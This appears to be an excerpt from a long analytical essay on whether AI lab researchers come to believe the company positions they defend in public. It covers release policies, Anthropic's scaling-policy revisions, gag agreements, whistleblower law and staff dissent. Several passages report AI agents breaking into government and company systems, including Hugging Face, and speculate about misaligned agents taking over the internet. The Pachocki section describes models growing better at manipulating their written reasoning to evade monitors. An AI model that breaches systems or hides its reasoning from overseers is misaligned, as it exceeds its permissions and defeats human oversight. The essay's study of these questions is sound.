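If joining an AI company works as registration did in Connecticut, employees may come to think better of their own executives and worse of rival companies while keeping much the same view of how dangerous AI is. This would apply as much to an engineer who never speaks in public as to a researcher who later defends the company regularly on podcasts. Someone who compared spokespeople with outsiders instead of with their colleagues could easily mistake the effect of joining for an effect of the podcasts.

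The field studies offer less evidence about what a public defence adds, because a vote is secret and requires no argument. A researcher on a podcast spends an hour giving reasons under their own name. If producing arguments is the main cause of self-persuasion, as some of the laboratory evidence suggests, an interview should change the speaker's attitudes more than voting changes a voter's. The publicity itself may add little, since an audience made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Kim, Allen and colleagues.

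Voters, like debaters, rarely find out whether they were right, so the voting studies also cannot show how much seeing the results of a release would correct a researcher's view.

The Hong Kong result suggests that behaviour is an unreliable guide to conviction. Students marched again a year later without any clear sign that their opinions had changed, apparently in part because they had made friends who also marched. Similarly, a researcher may keep appearing on podcasts because they have got to know the hosts and the communications team, so their tenth appearance is not good evidence that they believe the company's case more firmly than at their first.

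## What lab researchers defend in public, and whether their views moved

Judging whether defending an employer changed a researcher's mind requires knowing what the researcher defended. The best-known arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic are about how to release new models and whether a company concerned about AI's risks should build the most advanced ones at all.

### Staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. OpenAI feared that people would misuse the model, and a staged release would give it and others time to watch for misuse before the most capable version was out.

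The main objection to the staged release of GPT-2 is that it was too much caution for such a weak model, and OpenAI now says something close to that. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, and that treating GPT-2 with "outsized caution" was practice for that moment. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, which makes practicing on a weak one less valuable. Staging also gains little time if a competitor can release a similar model in the meantime.

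The objection weakens as models become more powerful. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of an advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

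### Iterative deployment

Since GPT-2, OpenAI has usually followed a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that it and society can learn from their use. OpenAI argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual releases give people time to adapt. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the policy at a New York Times conference in November 2026. He said that confronting reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems and those of several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman called these incidents part of the learning process.

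Critics can reply that learning from mistakes works only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and that the people harmed by them never agreed to take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he fears a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A defender of iterative deployment could answer that no laboratory test reveals how millions of people will use a model. That is a good argument for releasing models in small steps, but it doesn't show how quickly those steps should follow one another.

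OpenAI also benefits from the policy because it earns money from its releases. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes a similar point about the principles Altman published in April 2026, one of which justifies OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power. A convenient argument can still be correct, but a spokesperson has an extra reason to accept it.

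OpenAI now attaches more conditions to the policy. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and that OpenAI may need to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", as quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's speed. By late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

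### The race to the top

Anthropic has to justify building advanced AI while warning that it could be catastrophic. It does so by appealing to a "race to the top", the claim that a safety-minded company at the frontier pushes its rivals towards better safety practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as the best example of how this works. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

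Amodei concedes that although a leading company can push others harder to improve, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Critics think this acceleration could cancel out much or all of the benefit. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company had "largely initiated" the race to build self-improving AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public should not set the race's pace.

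The strength of the critics' case depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic withdrew. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that many of them don't want to slow down and would welcome its withdrawal. If that is right, Anthropic adds little to the speed of the race. But by September 2026, as Karpf notes, Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for slower progress. Their replies suggest that at least some rivals would now consider slowing down together, though it is easy to agree in public.

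Anthropic (2026) also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic influenced what rivals publish, but it does not show that the overall risk fell, because it leaves out how much Anthropic's models sped up everyone else.

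Anthropic currently holds that AI development should slow but not stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The pause Anthropic announced in November 2026 applies to general release.

### How Anthropic revised its scaling policy

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023 and consisted of conditional commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company defined the safeguards for its next level, ASL-3, in detail but left those for higher levels mostly undefined.

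Anthropic's version history records a series of adjustments:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after the company had missed a deadline by three days |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
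| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause development |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's oversight trust request outside reviews of its risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic has since moved to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

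Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy mattered most, and the company gave three reasons for it. First, tests could no longer rule out that a model's biological knowledge was dangerous but could not confirm it either, which left a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

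Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Outside readers saw this as a retreat. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is largely giving up hard barriers to release and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic did narrow its security standard in the month it first had to apply it.

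Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old version created an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company would have had to pause if it had. He does not think this led staff to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects them to find it easier to be honest when their findings don't trigger an automatic penalty. That is plausible, though a company that wants to sell its next model has a reason to judge it safe under any policy.

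Company policy reversals are useful for studying self-persuasion because people who defended the old policy have to decide what to say about the new one. If a researcher's stated view changes on the same day as the company's, the researcher may be acting out of loyalty or may have wanted the change all along.

### Looking for self-persuasion in dated statements

Suppose one could read everything a spokesperson had said about early release, in order. The most useful statements would come from before they joined the company, from just before they first defended the policy, and from some time afterwards. For comparison, one would need the views of a similar colleague who never spoke in public. The estimate would then be

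effect = (spokesperson's change) − (colleague's change)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the spokesperson and the colleague are both 60 percent confident in the policy before the first interview. A year later the spokesperson is at 75 percent and the colleague at 70, so the estimated effect of defending the policy publicly is 15 − 10 = 5 points. Events that both of them saw should change their confidence equally, so that change cancels out. If the company had picked someone already convinced, the spokesperson would have started higher.

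Even a clear result could have other explanations. The company might have chosen the spokesperson because their confidence was already rising, so it helps to have a statement from before they joined as well as one from just before the first interview. The spokesperson might also have received internal briefings that the colleague never saw.

People rating the texts should not know who wrote each one or when. They should score separately how favourable it is, how certain it is, and how many conditions it includes. Otherwise they could mistake a loss of qualifications for a change of side. Downing and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a loss may come with repetition. Raters should also compare statements made to similar audiences and prefer documents from the time to later recollections, because audience tuning can affect both what people say and what they remember.

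Company web pages can also change. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from OpenAI's page that calls the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate", but another version of the page uses the milder word "outsized".

The biggest gap is the colleague. Staff who never speak in public leave no public record, so outsiders can observe only the first half of the formula. Sample size is another obstacle. At the debating tournaments, arguing a side moved people's factual beliefs by roughly 3.5 points out of 100. If a person's change of view, as raters score it, had a standard deviation of 15 points (an assumed figure), the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect would be about

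16 × 15² / 3.5² ≈ 290

A small set of essays and interviews could not reveal an effect of that size. Individual records can still show what someone believed on a given date, and sometimes that they believed something before they defended it in public.

### Holden Karnofsky's record

Karnofsky's record is unusually long. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 he worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of scaling policies. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* explains his later move to a think tank. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in the company well before he worked there. His post on the scaling policy states that the views are his own and not Anthropic's.

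| When | Position on pausing and commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR's proposal let a company keep scaling in some cases if rivals would not stop, provided it said openly that this was no longer safe | METR's post, quoted by *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* |
| Before joining Anthropic | Favoured "precommitments" to have protections ready or else pause; said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him | *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* |
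| July 2025 | Wanted slower progress, but thought it would be bad overall if everyone with his concerns left AI companies | Wiblin |
| February 2026 | Opposed binding one company to pause alone; thought that safety could not be left to companies | *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* |

Some of his views barely changed. He favoured regulation before he joined and still did in 2026, and six months into the job he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. His views moved most clearly on binding commitments, which he says proved harder to get right than he had thought. He also writes that unilateral commitments were never a good idea. This is in tension with his earlier enthusiasm for precommitments, though the 2023 proposal already had an escape clause, and he had not said that a company should pause regardless of what its rivals did.

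He attributes the change in his views to what he learned. He says he saw the old policy get Anthropic to make its models harder to misuse, then fail to produce a realistic plan for the next level. He also cites evidence from after he joined. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, a well-funded trial had still not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high.

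Selection would produce much the same record as self-persuasion. Someone who had helped invent scaling policies and cared about making them practical for companies was likely to take a job improving one. The staff member who had pushed hardest for the rewrite was also a natural choice to defend it at length.

Self-persuasion would also fit, because he had spent about a year arguing for the change before he published it. But neither the July 2025 interview nor the February 2026 post can have given him the view, since he was already arguing for it before either. If advocacy helped form the view, it must have been earlier advocacy, perhaps in meetings with colleagues, and outsiders have no record of those. Nothing in the public record makes one of these explanations clearly more likely than the others.

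### Dario Amodei's record

Amodei co-founded Anthropic, so there is no statement from before he joined. He was working on AI risks by 2016, so his concern about them predates his reasons to defend the company.

Amodei has changed his stated view of how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says that proposals to slow AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly because, he says, AI has begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do.

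Those reasons are specific and recent, as one would expect if he had learned something. But Amodei's view of whether Anthropic should be at the frontier has not changed in the same way. Two months later he wrote that the company's record "validates the overall strategy", while admitting to many mistakes. He may be right, and he has seen far more of the evidence than outsiders have, but he has also had more occasion to defend this claim than any other.

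Amodei has argued in public for years both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should build it, and repeating either argument could have strengthened his own belief in it. His views could also reflect selection, because people who doubted that a safety-minded company should build advanced AI were unlikely to found one. Commercial interest may also have played a part. Amodei hopes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies keep their commercial advantage, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed it. A leader might favour such a plan for honest reasons, selfish ones, or both.

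### Jakub Pachocki and Aidan Clark

Two senior researchers at OpenAI voiced new alarm within days of each other in September 2026. Such alarm should be rare if defending an employer reliably makes people more comfortable with what it is doing.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". One problem is that OpenAI looks for signs of bad intentions by reading its models' written reasoning, and its tests suggest that this is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to make international coordination a priority.

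He also defends his employer. He says that OpenAI pursues self-improving AI because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

It isn't clear that Pachocki's opinion had changed. He recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague saw early results and wondered how to alert people to their significance. If his memory is accurate, he may have been worried for three years and changed only what he said in public. A LessWrong commentary on *An Alien Mind* suggests a more immediate motive for speaking about monitoring. Leaked details of OpenAI's new model had caused alarm, and he had hurried to prevent misunderstandings that might lead rivals to neglect monitoring.

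Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted a shorter statement. As Slashdot quotes it, Clark was asking "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and was not sure. This suggests that Clark had not questioned the pace before, but it relies on Clark's own recollection. Checking whether Clark's view changed would require something Clark wrote about pace before that summer.

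Learning is an obvious possible explanation in both cases, since the Hugging Face incident and the faster progress that worried Amodei were recent. Selection works differently here than for company spokespeople. Journalists reported Clark's post because a senior researcher voicing doubt is news, while colleagues whose views had not changed had little reason to post anything. Self-persuasion can strengthen alarm as well as reassurance. Writing a long public warning requires searching for reasons to worry, so Pachocki may have finished the essay more concerned than when he started.

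These statements also don't rule out that defending OpenAI affected either of them. Self-persuasion only means that defenders end up more favourable to the company than they would otherwise have been. Suppose that bad news raises a silent colleague's worry from 30 to 60 on a scale of 100, and a frequent defender's from 30 to 50. The defender has become much more alarmed and would probably say so, but is still 10 points less worried than they would have been without defending the company.

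The September statements do suggest that any such effect is small enough for events to overcome. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Pachocki, Amodei and Coxon were among more than a thousand people who signed a call for governments to build a brake for self-improving models. Pachocki and Amodei had been defending rival companies, and Coxon was leaving the industry. When people in such different positions reach a similar conclusion at about the same time, the cause is more likely to be something they share than what each had argued for an employer. It could be the evidence, or worried colleagues influencing one another.

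## What AI companies let their staff say

Companies' rules about public speech influence what their researchers say. These rules could also influence what researchers believe, because they affect which arguments researchers practise aloud, how often, and whether they ever voice doubts.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher preparing for podcast interviews writes down six reasons for releasing a model early and four doubts about it. The communications team asks them to drop three of the doubts. If the researcher makes every remaining point in each of twenty interviews, they will state reasons in favour 120 times and a doubt 20 times. Without the team's request, they would have stated doubts 80 times. The researcher still knows about the three dropped doubts, but may have little reason to think about them unless an interviewer asks.

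### Four kinds of rule

Confidentiality rules bar staff from revealing information such as a model's design or unpublished test results. A researcher who has seen an alarming result can still say they oppose a release, but they can't give their best reason. The rules also stop defenders from citing reassuring results, though a company can choose to publish those.

In a communications review, the company checks what staff plan to say or publish. A reviewer who asks for a more favourable conclusion, unlike one who only removes a trade secret, gets the author to argue for something they might not have argued for otherwise.

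Agreed talking points give staff both the position and the arguments for it. Reading them out should persuade the speaker less than improvising would. But a good interview involves rephrasing the points, thinking of examples and answering objections, which is much closer to improvising. Judging by the 39-laboratory replication, being told to use the talking points may offer little protection against self-persuasion.

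A nondisparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. It doesn't require them to praise the company.

### Exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even admitting that the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

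OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign, Futurism reported. Altman apologised for the threat to equity and said he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents then suggested that he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms.

Six days after Piper's report, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork. Quartz quotes an exception for agreements in which the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

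Dissonance theory predicts that signing such an agreement would do little to change what a person believes. People without a strong reason to sign might justify it by deciding that there was little to criticise, but equity worth millions of dollars is an ample reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff may have mattered more to everyone else. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as saying that people speculated about a series of resignations because no former staff were talking. Current employees had less chance to learn from their former colleagues' reasons for leaving.

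In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline gives employees with doubts a chance to make the case against the company's position, though it doesn't inform the public.

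Anthropic had used similar terms more narrowly. In a July 2024 statement on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the company's past severance agreements had included nondisparagement clauses and that it was removing them from its standard terms. He said that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns. Former employees with other complaints had less assurance. Staff can sometimes negotiate individual terms too, as Joe Carlsmith did before joining Anthropic.

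### Reviewing research before publication

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also hoped people would take his warnings more seriously from outside the industry, because they often dismiss such claims from industry as hype.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said the company was reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals.

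An embargo only delays publication, but researchers who expect reviewers to block unflattering comparisons may stop making them. They would then have less unfavourable evidence to remember when they defend the company. This would resemble biased scanning, except that the one-sided search would begin with the choice of what to study. The newspaper's report does not show whether this happened.

Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, had left the company that September. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Other people close to the team said OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had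 told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

If Cunningham was right, this case is closer to the experiments than the DeepMind case is, because economists who act as advocates have to produce arguments for a side. But researchers who object may leave rather than persuade themselves, so a policy like this could make a team more favourable to its employer without changing anyone's views.

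### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The section doesn't mention journalists or the public.

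LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the California law. The law's protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, a group it defines unclearly, and leaves out contractors. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. New York protects people who report a risk of significant harm to even one person. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a large developer, although the employee can also sue for damages.

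SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. According to LawAI, the law protects employees from retaliation if they report to the government what they reasonably believe is a violation of this rule. If a researcher misled a podcast audience about these risks on the company's behalf, a colleague could probably report it to the attorney general, but the law would not protect the colleague for correcting the record on another podcast.

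Federal law offers private-sector AI staff no general protection for warning about dangers that break no law. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced a bill in 2025 to provide such protection. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from disclosing information to the federal government. In June 2026, the two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors.

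A House draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), also has a section against retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed all three proposals in August but thought each left gaps. Lawmakers were still trying to change the defence bill in mid-November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

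### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It has not published the details, but it told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

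All three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI objected, verbally and without specifics, to how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

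In a joint letter, they wrote that the dismissals and the way people were discussing them had made colleagues "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

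Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed the three. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could frighten colleagues into avoiding even permitted conversations if they don't know which ones broke the rules. However, the evidence of fear comes mainly from the former employees, who have an interest in how people see their dismissal.

California's SB 53 might not help someone dismissed for talking to an outside evaluator, because its whistleblower section doesn't list evaluators among the people an employee can tell. An employee who reported a catastrophic danger to a manager would have a stronger claim. If they showed that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

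Fear would mostly keep people quiet, but it might also lead some to praise the company to seem loyal. If they knew they were acting out of fear, their own views might change little, like those of the speakers in the audience-tuning experiments who slanted their messages for money.

### Researchers who post freely

Many researchers seem to face few restrictions on ordinary posting. Besides the dismissals, Curi describes "largely freewheeling" policies that let staff celebrate their successes, attack rivals and comment on the AI race. Some use this freedom to criticise their employer's strategy (see the next section). This is good evidence that companies don't script everything their researchers say, but Curi mainly describes a small group of elite scientists. A junior employee under the same written policy may be more careful.

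Free posting could also produce more self-persuasion than strict control. A researcher who regularly explains on social media why their company's approach is better than a rival's is defending their own view to other people, much like some participants in Briñol and colleagues' studies. Critics inside the company get similar practice arguing against it, so loose rules might move the two groups' views further apart without making the staff as a whole more favourable to their employer.

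### Arguing for a position and keeping quiet

The experiments on self-persuasion mostly compare people who argued for a position with people who did not. They offer much less evidence about people who only withheld a view.

The little evidence available suggests that staying silent affects a person less than speaking does. In the first audience-tuning experiment, the control group that never wrote its message showed no memory bias. In Helmreich and Collins's video experiment, the effect of pay appeared whether or not students had promised to hide their real opinion, so it did not require enforced silence. Neither experiment resembles a lifelong ban on criticism.

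| Rule or policy | What the person does | How well the experiments apply |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Withholds certain facts | Poorly, unless the person also defends the company without those facts |
| Review that only removes material | Says less | Poorly |
| Review that asks for a more favourable case | Writes new arguments | Well |
| Talking points read aloud | Recites someone else's arguments | Partly, since improvising had more effect in some experiments |
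| Talking points used in an interview | Rephrases the arguments and answers objections | Well |
| Nondisparagement agreement | Avoids criticism | Poorly |
| Freedom to post | Chooses whether and what to argue | Well for people who argue often |

Rules that only silence people could still strengthen self-persuasion in their colleagues. Suppose a team of ten is evenly split over a release and four of the five doubters keep quiet. A spokesperson would hear five people in favour and one against. The study by Gordijn and colleagues suggests that apparent disagreement can moderate a speaker's view. The spokesperson would lose that reason to reconsider, even if no rule restricted their own speech.

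## Whether lab staff say in public what they think in private

A researcher who sounds more supportive of a release than they did a year ago may still have the same doubts but hide them better. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which is when social or material pressure leads people to state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private.

### How hidden dissent can surface suddenly

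Kuran set out the theory most fully in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People deciding what to say in public weigh how others will reward or punish them against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. They may also hope to influence the outcome, but one voice among thousands rarely does. If the discomfort is *C* and the penalty for dissent is *P*, a doubter speaks honestly when

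*C* > *P*

The penalty for dissenting openly usually shrinks as more people do it, since an employer can sideline one critic more easily than fifty. Each doubter therefore has a threshold, the number of open critics they need to see before they join in.

Ten employees who all privately think their company releases models too fast may still all stay silent. This happens if the two boldest will each speak only after one other person has, the third only after two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The team then appears to support the company's pace. If an alarming incident makes one of the two boldest willing to go first, all ten may speak out within days, although the other nine haven't changed their minds. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

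### Telling falsification from self-persuasion

Preference falsification means saying something other than what one privately thinks. It can lead to self-persuasion, in which the private view changes to match the public one. Kuran argued that when people hide their doubts for long enough, private opinion changes too, because nobody hears the arguments behind those doubts.

Suppose a company's staff are on average 60 percent confident in its release policy. The company picks some of them by lot as spokespeople, and a year later they sound 80 percent confident in public. An honest anonymous survey could then produce any of these invented results:

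| Explanation | Spokespeople in public | Spokespeople in the survey | Silent colleagues in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-persuasion | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Some of each | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Learning from events everyone saw | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A survey of only the spokespeople would show whether their public statements differ from their private views, but not whether a change in those views came from self-persuasion or from learning. If the spokespeople were not chosen by lot, researchers would also need to survey them before they took the role, to rule out the possibility that people who already agreed with the employer were more likely to become spokespeople.

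A promise of anonymity may not be enough to get honest answers. Someone on a team of six who gives their job title and years of service could reasonably worry about being identified. Survey researchers have methods that hide each person's answer even from the people running the survey.

In one of these, called randomised response, each employee flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Suppose 200 employees answer the question "Did the company release its last model too early?" and 120 say yes. About 100 of them got heads and had to say yes, so about 20 of the other 100 really think so:

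true share = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2

Managers cannot infer an employee's opinion from a "yes", but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question.

A list experiment can hide each employee's answer without a coin flip. A random half of the employees see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, that the company released its last model too early. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent agree with the fifth statement. If only 10 percent admit this when asked directly, about 20 percent are hiding it. But with 100 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in individual counts, the margin of error is nearly 30 points, so the method would not work on a small research team.

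Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI company staff that uses either method. The evidence from 2026 is mainly what staff said under their own names.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. An early version of the statement's page listed 1,171 signatures, and by September it had more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

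The petition is weaker evidence of dissent than it appears from those numbers. It does not criticise any company or ask one to slow down now. It says competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, which is much the same reason the companies give for their own behaviour. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A researcher could sign the petition and still believe everything they had said in defence of their employer.

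The risk of signing depended on the company. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that both companies' official accounts then backed the petition. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Someone there who thought the danger was exaggerated might even have signed to fit in, which would be preference falsification in the opposite direction.

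At Meta, by contrast, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed anyway. Signatures from Meta are therefore better evidence of what signers privately think, although a chief scientist has less to fear from disagreeing with the boss than a new recruit does.

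### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nolan quotes him as saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He wrote that Anthropic staff had deeply absorbed what was at stake, unlike staff at OpenAI, but were caught in a race to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

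Coxon also described something close to preference falsification. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, their public statements understate how dangerous they think AI is.

This account comes from one former employee, who did not name the people he meant. Softening one's words for a journalist is also milder than stating a view one rejects. And a senior researcher talking privately to a worried colleague may have sounded more frightened than they were, just as they may have sounded calmer than they were to a reporter.

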